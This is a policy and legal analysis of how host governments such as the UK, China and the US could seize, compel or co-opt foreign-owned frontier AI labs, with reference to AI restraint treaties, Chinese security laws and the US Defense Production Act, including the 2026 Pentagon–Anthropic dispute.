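# Host-state seizure or compulsion of foreign-owned AI research labs

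## Seizing, compelling and co-opting a foreign-owned AI lab

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems run research offices outside their home countries. Staff at these offices live under local law, and the host government could in principle seize an office, give it orders, or recruit its staff away from the company. This would matter most if states had agreed to limit advanced AI, because the host government might use the researchers to build what the agreement forbids. There is no known case of a government taking any of these steps against a frontier AI lab (one that works at or near the limit of what AI systems can do), so the evidence has to come from statutes, wartime confiscations and recent disputes over other kinds of company.

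The *home state* is the country where the lab's parent company is headquartered, and the *host state* is the country where the lab and its staff are located. For the London office of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, the home state is the United States and the host state is the United Kingdom. A *restraint regime* is an agreement, or a set of coordinated national rules, that limits the development of advanced AI. *Breakout*, a term from nuclear arms control, is when a state stops complying with a restraint regime and openly or secretly builds what the regime forbids.

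No treaty limiting frontier AI is in force as of December 2026, so the regime is hypothetical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China might check each other's compliance with a bilateral agreement. One rule it considers is a cap on the computing power used in a single training run, with inspectors who count the AI chips in each data center and install cameras to make sure the chips stay there. Scher and Thiergart use the cap as a stand-in for a rule that might be better, under which a project could go ahead only after international approval of a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe). They think AI safety is not yet understood well enough to analyse that rule properly.

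### Breaking a promise, or never having made one

Suppose the United Kingdom had signed a treaty with such a ceiling and then broke it by setting DeepMind's London researchers to work on a model above the ceiling. Its treaty partners could use chip counts and inspections to catch it, so it would have good reason to hide the project. Scher and Thiergart expect a cheating state to do things like spread one training run over many modest data centers (of 5,000 chips, for example), so they would monitor fairly small sites as well. They also rate whistleblower programs and interviews as likely to be effective. That should especially worry a government planning to use a foreign-owned lab, since the people on the secret project would have an employer and close colleagues abroad, and any of them might talk.

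The other possibility is that the host never joined, and the rules bind only the home state and its companies. Scher and Thiergart describe a version of this in which international cooperation might be unnecessary if the United States kept its lead through strong export controls on AI chips and very strong security around model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. The US government could then control frontier development through domestic regulation, at least in the short term, without fearing that the same work would continue elsewhere.

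An overseas research office is a gap in that arrangement because the two safeguards cover chips and weights, but not the people there who know how to build the next model. American rules can limit what Google's London staff work on by regulating Google. They do not bind the British government, and they have much less power over a British engineer who has resigned.

Strictly speaking, only a member of the regime can break out of it. A non-member host that takes over a lab breaks no promise about AI, though it may well break promises about how it treats foreign investors. It also has less need for secrecy. To everyone else, the result would look much the same as a breakout, because a frontier program would be running where the limits do not apply.

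A restraint regime might also make a lab easier to take over. If the home state forbids the company to do frontier research, researchers in its foreign offices would have less to do and perhaps less reason to stay, and the host state could attract them by offering to let them continue their work. This is a guess about how people would behave under rules that do not yet exist, but staff's current loyalty to their employer may not predict what they would do under those rules.

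### Three routes to control

*Seizure* means taking ownership or management of a firm, by nationalization, requisition or a state-appointed manager. International lawyers call a state's taking of foreign-owned property *expropriation*. A *custodian* is the official or appointee who manages seized enemy-owned property for the state in wartime.

*Compulsion* means ordering a firm or its employees to do something or hand something over, without changing who owns the firm. A demand for a copy of the model weights would be compulsion, whether made under China's intelligence law or another country's emergency powers. So would an *exit ban*, a government order that stops a person from leaving the country.

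*Co-option* means winning over staff or local managers through pay, patriotism, pressure or secret recruitment. The company may keep its office and legal rights but lose its staff, or some staff may stay while also working for someone else without the company's knowledge.

| | Seizure | Compulsion | Co-option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A day to occupy the office if the legal power exists; far longer to get research going again | Days to issue an order; longer if the company stalls or goes to court | Months or years in secret; weeks if the state openly hires a whole team |
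| Visibility | Public almost at once | Can stay secret where the law forbids the recipient to disclose the order | Low for a few recruits; a mass departure is obvious |
| Legal form | Statute, decree or emergency order, often followed by a claim for compensation | An order, warrant or license condition addressed to the firm or a named person | An ordinary job contract, or no legal form at all |
| Cooperation needed from staff | Little to take the premises, a great deal to continue the work | Enough to carry out the order honestly | Willing help from the recruits, none from anybody else |

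These entries are estimates based on how each route works, and a particular host's laws could change any of them. They suggest that seizure, the fastest route, may not be the most productive, because headquarters would learn of it within hours and could cut the office off. An office under a secret order, or one with a few recruited insiders, keeps its normal connections as long as the company suspects nothing.

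A host's choice of method would depend partly on whether it belongs to the regime. A member that wants to cheat would lean towards secret orders and recruitment, at least until it was ready to renounce the regime publicly. A host outside the regime could seize the lab openly. A government could also combine methods, for example by appointing a manager, barring senior researchers from leaving and doubling everyone's pay in the same week.

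Cooperation is the hardest item in the table for a government to force. An official can check whether a steel mill has met its quota much more easily than whether a researcher who reports a failed experiment really tried. A state may want the lab because it lacks AI experts of its own, in which case it would be badly placed to judge the researcher's effort.

### What a lab consists of

Besides its premises, a frontier lab has people, code, model weights, data for training and testing, and *compute*, the chips and data centers used to train and run AI models. Much of what its people know is *tacit knowledge*, skill that people acquire by practice and that documents do not fully convey, such as a feel for why a large training run is going wrong. The code includes the software that runs training across thousands of chips, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. An overseas office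 also has links to headquarters: logins, shared code and computing systems, money, and daily conversation with colleagues responsible for other parts of the work. Some of these things may be outside the host state's borders, and a host that captures one of them does not automatically get the rest.

### Four foreign-owned labs

Google DeepMind in London is the largest of the examples here, and its host state is a close ally of its home state. Its founders set it up in London in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and its headquarters are still there (Kahn, 2025, *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*). The most recent public figures for its size come from a union drive. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the union would represent around 1,000 staff, and the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* gave a figure of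 more than 1,000 workers at the London offices. On November 12, the CWU and Unite asked a government arbitration body to clear the way for a ballot. Roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles would qualify, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, gives 1,200 and treats that as the whole London office. If the unions' application does leave out staff in other roles, the true total is higher, so 1,000 to 1,200 is best read as a minimum.

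British AI research depends heavily on DeepMind. An essay on British industrial policy by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, cites a 2023 calculation that the United Kingdom's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers falls from 7.2 to 1.9 percent without DeepMind. In a 2018 essay called "AI Nationalism", the British investor Ian Hogarth asked whether the government should have blocked DeepMind's sale to Google, and whether there was still a case for buying the lab back and making it independent. Hogarth had a purchase in mind rather than a confiscation, but his question shows that people in a friendly host country can come to see a foreign-owned lab as a national asset that the country has lost.

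The same essay also gives a reason to doubt that owning the lab would be enough. DeepMind cited access to compute as a reason to sell itself to Google, and by a 2023 count, which is now old, the United Kingdom had 1.4 percent of the world's computing capacity, behind Italy, Russia and Finland. A government that took the London office without Google's data centers would still face some version of the compute problem that led the founders to sell.

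An allied host can also get a lot by asking. Under a partnership that Kahn describes, British scientists receive priority access to several of DeepMind's research tools, and the company works with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, on monitoring how models reason. Both sides contribute people and research resources, and neither pays the other. As long as terms like these last, the British government has little to gain from force. A restraint regime could change that, because it might bar Google from giving the help the government most wanted.

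The union drive also provides some evidence, though mixed, of how DeepMind's staff would react to state orders. The CWU traces the campaign to the company's decision in 2025 to drop its commitments not to use workers' skills for weapons or surveillance tools, and the staff want a right to refuse projects on moral grounds. People who organise for that right seem unlikely to work quietly on a secret state program. But their complaints concern the Israeli military and, for one organiser who spoke to Steinhorn, the US government. A British government might therefore find more sympathy than expected if it presented a takeover as a way of getting the technology out of American hands.

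OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco and have much smaller offices in London. OpenAI employs around 200 people there, of whom only about 30 are researchers and the rest work in engineering, sales, policy and other functions, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to move to first permanent London office* (2026). The London teams contribute to Codex, the company's coding agent, and to the development of future models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces first permanent London office in UK expansion push*, so their work is close to the core of the business. For now, OpenAI is expanding its staff in Britain faster than its computing capacity. It has committed to making London its largest research hub outside San Francisco, and its new office, due to open in 2027, has room for 544 people. In the week before it announced that office, it paused its main British data center project, according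 to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*.

Anthropic had more than 200 employees in London in April 2026, including about 60 AI safety researchers, according to company figures in Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026). It has taken office space for about 800 people. It is hard to say how useful the safety researchers would be to a state seeking breakout, because they study frontier models closely but their main job is not training larger ones.

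AI firms are expanding in London, which increases what a British government could seize or compel. They signed for 565,000 square feet of office space there in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025, according to Constantin (2026), in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*. Those offices may take time to fill with staff.

Microsoft Research Asia is the case in which the host state, China, is a rival of the owner's home state, the United States. Microsoft founded the lab in 1998, and Microsoft Research Asia's *About us* lists labs and staff in Beijing, Shanghai, Vancouver, Tokyo, Singapore and Hong Kong but gives no headcount. When Microsoft was opening the Vancouver branch, the technology site Fudzilla reported that the lab in China had 200 people. American officials were then asking whether Microsoft could keep an advanced lab in China, and the company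 replied that it had set up guardrails to keep the researchers off politically sensitive work.

The figure of 200 may well be too high by now. Microsoft moved some of its AI researchers from China to Vancouver in 2023, and in 2024 it offered to relocate AI and cloud staff in China to countries such as the United States, Australia and Ireland, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts Hundreds of Azure Jobs in China*. A company that distrusts its host government can reduce what that government could seize by moving staff out, if it starts early and the government lets them leave. American companies see little danger in Britain and are expanding their labs there. Of these four labs, the largest by headcount is therefore in a country whose government has so far shown the least sign of wanting to take it by force.

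Two questions follow, and they can have different answers. The first is whether a host state can take control of a lab like these, given its own laws, the treaties it has signed, and how the company and the home state respond. The second is whether it would then have a working research program, or only staff without their models and chips who may no longer be willing to help.

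## What Chinese law lets the state demand of a foreign-owned lab

Microsoft Research Asia's staff in Beijing and Shanghai work under a set of security laws that China has written or rewritten since 2014. The best known abroad is the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), which the National People's Congress, the country's legislature, passed that June. Minor amendments in 2018 did not change the duties described here. Most of the law's 32 articles concern the intelligence arms of the state security organs, the police and the military. About a dozen affect companies and their employees.

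### Duties and safeguards in the intelligence law

Article 7 requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep any secrets of that work they learn. Under Article 14, an agency lawfully doing intelligence work may invoke this duty by asking organizations and citizens for "necessary" support, assistance and cooperation.

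The Chinese verb in Article 14, *yaoqiu*, can mean either to request or to demand, so translations differ in force. *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Murray Scot Tanner, 2017) uses "demand", the legal website China Justice Observer uses "require", and *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, a paper on the Canadian government's website, uses "request". The difference matters less than it seems to, because Article 7 already makes helping a duty.

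Articles 16 and 17 are more specific. Intelligence officers with the required approval and papers may enter restricted places, question people, and read or take away relevant files, materials and items. They may also requisition vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, and install their own equipment there if necessary. When the task is over, they must promptly return what they took, pay the set fees and compensate the owner for any losses. Article 15 allows technical surveillance after a strict approval procedure.

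Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs intelligence work risks discipline by their employer, a warning or up to fifteen days of detention, and prosecution if the obstruction is a crime. Article 29 sets similar penalties for leaking secrets of intelligence work. Article 29 may be the bigger problem for a foreign company, because an engineer in Beijing could be jailed just for warning headquarters about a secret request.

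The law also contains safeguards. Agencies must respect human rights and protect the legitimate interests of individuals and organizations (Article 8). Their officers may not exceed their powers or disclose trade secrets (Article 19), and Article 31 provides for punishing those who do. Under Article 27, anyone may report an abuse, and nobody may retaliate against them. But as Tanner points out, no article gives a person the right to refuse a request or sets out a procedure for suspending an improper request during review.

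A few articles aim more to co-opt people than to compel them. Agencies may set up "cooperative relations" with individuals and organizations (Article 12), and the state commends people who make major contributions, protects them and their families if they are in danger, and resettles them if necessary. The Canadian paper suggests that these promises may address a problem for Chinese intelligence, which had a reputation for abandoning agents who got into trouble. The promises would give some encouragement to a researcher at a foreign-owned lab who was deciding whether to help, though the state might not keep them.

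### The dispute over its reach

Tanner argues that the 2017 law moved people's obligations "from intelligence 'defense' to 'offense'". China's Counterespionage Law of 2014 required companies and citizens to prevent and stop spying. The 2017 law requires them to help the state gather intelligence, and it doesn't define "intelligence work" or limit "organizations" to Chinese ones. A draft from May 2017 named "enterprises" among those who must assist, but the drafters later removed the word. Tanner doubts that this gives foreign firms much relief, since officials can still approach a firm's employees as citizens.

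The counterintelligence center of the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) came to much the same view in 2023. Its pamphlet *Safeguarding Our Future* warns that the law creates "affirmative" responsibilities for both foreign and Chinese entities, and that it may force Chinese nationals who work for American companies to assist. The pamphlet states that it is not legal advice. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) goes further and treats every Chinese citizen and company as a potential intelligence collector.

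Gu Bin, a law professor at Beijing Foreign Studies University, defended China's National Intelligence Law in the Financial Times. He argued that foreigners often misunderstand Article 7, which "does not authorize pre-emptive spying", and that intelligence work must be defensive (quoted in The Diplomat, *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law*, 2019). The telecoms company Huawei commissioned a similar 37-page opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. The firm argued that no statute empowers officials to demand a backdoor into Huawei's equipment, and that they cannot make a company act against its lawful interests (Yang, *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, 2019).

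The law's wording gives Gu only limited support. The one task Article 11 describes is defensive, to gather intelligence about foreign-backed acts that endanger China's security. But Article 10 has the agencies working both at home and abroad, and the purposes in Article 2 include informing major national decisions and protecting economic and social development. The word "defensive" does not appear in the law. The law does set a different limit, repeatedly requiring that intelligence work and help with it be lawful.

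The broadest reading also overstates what the law requires. Under Article 14, an agency must make a request, and what it requests must be necessary to its work. So an engineer at Microsoft Research Asia whom no official has approached is not under orders to collect anything.

Tanner's point about organizations is stronger for a research lab in Beijing than for a company based abroad. A foreign firm normally runs a lab in China through a subsidiary registered there, which is a Chinese legal person. The subsidiary would count as an "organization" even if the drafters meant only Chinese ones.

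The dispute is therefore over whether anyone can enforce the limits in the law. Yang put this question to lawyers in China. Wang Congwei, a partner at a Beijing firm, said that Huawei could not refuse a request, because several laws oblige companies to cooperate on national security. A partner at another Chinese firm, who asked not to be named, knew of no case in which a company had refused and said that China "does not have such a litigation path". This lawyer contrasted China with the United States, where Microsoft challenged in court a demand for data stored in Dublin and won on appeal (Congress then changed the law). Zhong Lun answered that such cases are rare, so the lack of a published precedent is normal.

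Court procedure makes the partner's account plausible. China's Administrative Litigation Law bars suits over acts of state in defense and foreign affairs, and the Supreme People's Court has excluded suits over steps that state security agencies take under the criminal procedure law. A demand under the intelligence law might fall outside both exclusions, but a company would have to bring a test case to find out. Zhong Lun also relied on the privacy provisions of China's constitution. Those provisions would do little to help a company in a civil suit, because the Supreme People's Court's 2016 rules on drafting judgments forbid judges to cite the constitution as the basis for a judgment.

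The intelligence law does not specify whether declining to help counts as obstruction, but a related counter-espionage rule suggests how officials would treat a refusal. Under that rule, quoted in The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws*, refusing assistance legally owed to the state security organs counts as showing an intention to obstruct them.

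The draft Data Security Law required security agencies to go through "strict approval procedures" before demanding data. DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China's Draft Data Security Law* saw this as a possible step towards narrowing the earlier intelligence law. Legislators kept the requirement when they passed the law in 2021. But the approval comes from within the government, and the same sentence of the law obliges companies to cooperate once officials have it.

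Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, thinks arguing over the law's wording misses how the state works. He says in *Huawei - Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call* that the government has many ways to put pressure on a company or a person, of which criminal prosecution is only one. The best-known case involving a foreign company supports this. In 2005, twelve years before the intelligence law, a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison after Yahoo had handed over information about his emails. The Canadian paper likewise finds that much of the law put into writing what the agencies were already doing.

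Tanner's reading, then, is the better guide to what a foreign-owned lab can expect when the state requests files or access. The limits are written into the law, but the lab would have to rely on the agencies to observe them.

### Applying the law to a lab in Beijing

The demands a host might make of an American-owned AI lab fit the law to very different degrees.

| Demand | Fit with the National Intelligence Law |
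|---|---|
| Let officers into the office and answer their questions | Good. Article 16 covers any individual, foreign staff included |
| Hand over code, research files or model weights stored in China | Probably good. Article 16 covers relevant files, materials and articles, though it does not mention software |
| Keep the demand secret from headquarters | Good, if the demand is itself a secret of intelligence work (Articles 7 and 29) |
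| Have a named Chinese engineer explain the code for a week | Good (Articles 7 and 14) |
| Have a foreign engineer do the same | Weak. The duty to assist falls on "citizens" and "organizations" |
| Lend the building and its communications equipment | Good, but the state must give them back and pay (Article 17) |
| Put the staff to work for years on a state AI model | Poor |
| Transfer ownership of the lab | None |

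Model weights are a hard case because they may not be in China. If Microsoft keeps its best models on American servers, officers searching the Beijing office will not find them there. The officers could ask a Chinese engineer to log in and download the files, and Article 14 of the intelligence law is broad enough to cover that request, but they would get only what Microsoft's access controls let the engineer reach. The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 gives the state further powers over anything on a Chinese network. Tanner describes its powers over company systems and proprietary code as far more specific than those in the intelligence law.

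The law is a poor basis for demanding years of directed research, because it concerns assistance with intelligence work, and training a frontier model is not obviously that. Article 22, however, requires the agencies to use science and technology to get better at identifying, screening, synthesizing and analysing intelligence, all tasks that suit a language model well. A state security bureau that wanted a lab's engineers to adapt a model for sorting intercepted messages would therefore have a decent textual argument. Its argument would be weaker if it wanted a general program to build the most capable model possible in breach of a treaty. But the Canadian paper reads "intelligence" in the law as covering activities that support state security as well as the collection of information, and an official could start from that reading to argue that the law covers such a program.

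Even on that stretched reading, the law is poorly designed for running a research program. It has no provisions on how long assistance may last, who directs it or what the engineer earns meanwhile. A state would normally settle these terms in a labor contract or a conscription law.

### Mobilization and expropriation

China's closest equivalent to such a conscription law is the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010. Its main powers depend on a formal decision. When the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is threatened, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress may decide on a general or partial mobilization, and the president then issues the order.

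Once that has happened, local governments can call on men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 for "national defense service". The law defines this as supporting military operations, preventing and relieving war damage, and helping to keep public order. It exempts kindergarten staff, teachers in compulsory education, pregnant women and people who work for intergovernmental organizations, among others, but it has no exemption for employees of foreign companies. Under a separate chapter, organizations that the state has assigned to military research and production must organize the research and deliver on time.

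This law comes closer than the others to authorizing the directed research that the intelligence law does not cover. A government could plausibly describe work on a military AI system as supporting military operations. The duty falls on citizens, so it would not cover foreign researchers at the lab.

Governments at county level and above can also requisition civilian resources during a mobilization if official reserves run short. These resources include facilities, equipment, sites and other materials that an organization owns or uses, which would cover a server room. Whether they include model weights or unpublished research is less clear, since the law is aimed at physical goods. The government must return what it has used, restore anything it has altered and compensate the owner for direct losses, so the company would still own its lab.

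The need for a presidential mobilization order limits how useful these powers would be for breakout from an AI treaty. A country that had signed one and wanted to cheat quietly would gain little from them. But if a war over Taiwan had already begun, the order would exist for other reasons, and taking over an American lab would be a minor addition.

The Foreign Investment Law, in force since January 2020, governs whether the state can take ownership of a foreign-owned lab. Article 20 generally bars the state from expropriating foreign investment, but in special circumstances the state may expropriate it or requisition it (take its use but not ownership). The state must act in the public interest, follow statutory procedure and pay prompt, fair and reasonable compensation. The implementing regulations set compensation for expropriation at market value, forbid discrimination and let the investor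 challenge the decision through administrative review or in court.

Article 20 lets China legally expropriate an American lab under "special circumstances", which is a broad phrase. But the expropriation must be in accordance with the law, so officials need another statute that sets out a procedure. China has detailed procedures for expropriating land and buildings, but nothing comparable for a research company whose value is in its staff and software. The Patent Law allows compulsory licenses in an emergency or in the public interest, but these cover only patented inventions, and much of what makes a frontier lab valuable is unpatented know-how.

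Article 22 of the same law prohibits officials from using administrative means to force a foreign investor to transfer technology. Officials who demanded a lab's training code so that a Chinese competitor could use it would fairly clearly break that rule. If state security officers made the same demand and called it intelligence work, two statutes would conflict, and for the reasons above, the company would have little chance of getting a judge to choose between them.

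### Keeping people and technology in the country

Exit bans have a firmer legal basis than most of the powers described above. Under the Exit and Entry Administration Law of 2012, border officers must stop a foreigner from leaving if they are a suspect or defendant in a criminal case, or if they have an unresolved civil case and a court has barred them from leaving. Chinese citizens are easier to keep in the country, because they can also be stopped if the authorities think their departure might endanger national security or interests.

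Article 33 of the Counterespionage Law, added in the 2023 revision, closely fits the case of an AI researcher. It lets the national state security authority bar a Chinese citizen from leaving the country for a set period if the person might harm national security, or cause major losses to national interests, once abroad. The authority does not have to suspect the person of a crime. For suspected spies of any nationality, a provincial state security office can impose the ban. The bar for suspicion is low because Article 4 defines espionage broadly. In China Daily's English text, *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the definition goes beyond state secrets and intelligence. It also covers stealing, or unlawfully handing over, any other document or data that bears on the country's security or interests.

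Microsoft's 2024 offer to relocate its AI and cloud staff therefore depended on China letting them leave. An exit ban on a dozen senior researchers would have been lawful under these provisions and would have kept in China the people the company most wanted to move, but it would not have obliged them to do research for the state.

The broad definition of espionage also affects routine exchanges between a lab and its parent company. ODNI warns that almost any document or data could count as relevant to national security. Beijing has let Microsoft run a research lab in China for decades, so officials evidently do not treat all sharing of results as a crime. They could start to, and staff would have to guess what they could legally share.

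Two further laws described by ODNI could hinder a home state trying to enforce a restraint regime on its companies' foreign offices. The Data Security Law lets the Chinese government block transfers of data out of China and refuse foreign governments' requests for it, so American inspectors might not get the Beijing lab's computing logs. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 allows action against anyone who helps carry out foreign sanctions on China, and does not define what counts as helping. If Washington ordered Microsoft to stop frontier work in Beijing, China might treat the company's compliance as an offense, which would give it leverage over the lab without having to order the staff to do anything new.

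On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. The government updates the catalogue fairly often, and it added battery manufacturing in July 2025, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). Public comment on the proposal closed on November 15. The ministries had not published a final version by early December, so the new bans and license requirements are still proposals.

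Since October 16, however, anyone exporting a listed technology has had to first register the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value with the Ministry of Commerce, even if the transfer was already under way. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or itself passes from a domestic owner or controller to a foreign one. The ministry can add other cases by notice.

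*China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents built for settings such as national defense. In answers published by CCTV News (2026), the commerce ministry's spokesperson named AI-driven generation of malicious code among the banned items and said that most AI technology could still be exported freely. Only technologies listed as restricted would need a license. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), a Chinese magazine article on the proposal, gives the thresholds. Large-model technology would be restricted if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable. Agent technology would be restricted if it met any one of several tests, such as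 coordinating 60 or more agents at once with specified speed and consistency.

A lab like Microsoft Research Asia would be more likely to meet the tests for agents, because a small team can develop a method for coordinating agents without a giant training run. Neither its American ownership nor its place in a larger company clearly exempts it from the rules. The ministry's spokesperson said, in answers published by CCTV News, that the test is whether restricted technology leaves China. Research that a Beijing team assigns to its parent in Redmond, Washington, would seem to meet that test.

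The exemptions are generous, at least for now. The controls don't cover technology already public through open-source release or academic papers, which helps a lab that publishes much of its work. The ministry also promised automatic licenses for joint research that uses overseas resources, and CCTV News reported it as saying that companies could export such technology essentially as soon as they declared it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreign customers could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. But the state would gain the power to block transfers of the underlying methods.

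Rong traces the proposal partly to Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company. Beijing had blocked its sale to Meta in April, but Manus was hard for China to deal with because it had already moved its staff and technology to Singapore. The new rules would let officials step in earlier. If they were applied to a foreign-owned lab, China could object when the parent company tried to transfer its Beijing researchers' work to its home country, but would gain no claim to code and models that headquarters had developed elsewhere.

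### Frequency of use and the quality of compelled work

None of these statutes shows how often the state uses its powers. The lawyers who spoke to Yang knew of no company that had openly refused an intelligence request and stayed in China. That could be because companies always comply, because they settle disagreements in private, or because the agencies seldom ask for anything a company would resist. The secrecy duty in Article 7 makes it hard for outsiders to tell these explanations apart. There is also little evidence of how the state would use the mobilization law, because China is not known to have ordered a national mobilization since the law took effect.

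The texts are even less informative about how well compelled staff would work. Yahoo could comply with a demand for account records by handing them over, and the police could see at once whether it had. A researcher's effort is much harder to check, so an official would have trouble using Article 28 against an engineer whose experiments kept failing. The threat of fifteen days in detention may well get an officer access to a file server, but it is much less likely to make someone share a good idea they would rather keep.

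## Seizure and compulsion powers elsewhere, and the limits in international law

Other governments that host AI labs have powers comparable to China's. American, British and Australian officials can give orders to private companies, sometimes in secret, and American and British emergency laws allow outright confiscation. The main differences from China are how much has to happen before officials can use these powers and whether a court can stop them.

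| Law | Who can be ordered to do what | Trigger | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Production Act (1950) | Any capable person or company: accept defense contracts and perform them first; supply goods, services and facilities on set conditions | The president thinks it necessary or appropriate for national defense | Objection to the Commerce Department; federal court |
| US International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Anyone under US jurisdiction: use, transfer or stop using property in which foreigners have an interest, or lose it during hostilities | A declared emergency over a foreign threat; for confiscation, armed hostilities or an attack | None in the act itself; constitutional and other claims in federal court |
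| UK Civil Contingencies Act (2004), Part 2 | Anyone: give up property, carry out assigned functions, stay in or keep out of a place | An emergency that threatens serious damage, including war | Judicial review; a vote in Parliament within seven days |
| UK National Security and Investment Act (2021) | Parties to a takeover or asset deal: undo it, or accept conditions on the business | A change of control that may endanger national security | Judicial review, normally within 28 days |
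| UK Investigatory Powers Act (2016), notices | Telecommunications operators: build or keep up means of access; help the intelligence services | A minister finds it necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner approves | Review by the minister; a specialist tribunal |
| Australian assistance law (2018) | Communications providers, including software developers: give technical help or build a new capability | Serious crime or national security | Expert assessment; limited judicial review |

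### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the president could steer industry towards military needs. Its main power of compulsion, in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, lets the president make a company accept a defense contract and perform it ahead of its other work. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defense. Neither use requires a declared emergency. Only controlling a material's general distribution in the civilian market requires the president to find that the material is scarce and essential.

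The power to prioritize government orders is used routinely. According to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), applying it to an AI company would mean serving the government first, with the same model that other customers use. The allocation power is much less tested. Officials used it to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic, but have otherwise hardly used it.

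The Defense Production Act applies to any person the president finds capable of the work and makes no exception for foreign-owned companies, so the president could use it on a Chinese- or British-owned lab in California. But it expressly excludes employment contracts, so the president can order a lab to take on a project but cannot order an engineer to work there. The Thirteenth Amendment's ban on involuntary servitude would make it hard to force the engineer by other means. Under another section of the U.S. Code, anyone who obeys an order under the act is protected from damages, even if the order later turns out to be invalid. A foreign parent's threat to sue its American managers would therefore do little to stop them from complying.

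The DPA does not let the government take ownership of a company. It originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to avert a strike without authority from Congress. A president who wanted to nationalize a foreign-owned lab in peacetime would probably need a new law, and the Fifth Amendment would require compensation. Buying a share of the company would be easier. The US government acquired stakes in 40 companies in little more than a year, starting with 9.9 percent of Intel in August 2025, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen 2026).

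Most DPA powers are due to expire on December 11, 2026. The original date was September 30, but a stopgap law extended it, according to the text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026). A House bill would renew the powers until 2031, but would let the president use the compulsion powers only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The bill passed committee 41 to 0 in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), and had no companion bill in the Senate by mid-August.

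### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon came close to testing whether the Defense Production Act (DPA), a law written for materials such as steel and copper, can compel work on an AI model. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to agree to the Pentagon's terms. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that officials threatened to invoke the DPA if the company refused.

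Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands the Pentagon might have made. The first was for the existing model without the contractual limits. The government could argue that this was the same product on different terms, and that the president may allocate services on any conditions. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of what it sold, and that it did not offer Claude to anyone without them. Charlie Bullock, who has analyzed how the DPA applies to AI, thought neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation wording arguably favors the government.

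The other possible demand was that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safeguards, which is closer to what a state seeking breakout would want. The government had some support for this too, because the DPA's definition of services includes developing a critical technology item. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have also taken the view that the government can force a company to accept contracts for products it does not ordinarily make.

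James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court, finds no such power in the text and thinks Congress would have to grant it clearly. The regulations partly support him, since they let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Courts have also become skeptical of agencies that claim vast powers from ambiguous wording, and the Supreme Court recently struck down most of the administration's emergency tariffs on that ground.

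The nearest precedent for ordering a technology company to build something new is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A federal magistrate judge in New York refused, holding that the government wanted a power that Congress had chosen not to give it. The government would have had a stronger case against Anthropic, because the DPA explicitly authorizes compulsion, whereas the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that fills gaps in courts' powers. Forced retraining might also have violated the First Amendment, but it is unsettled whether choices about how to train a model count as protected expression.

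Joel Dodge, an expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, said both demands would have been unprecedented. No administration had used the law to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe.

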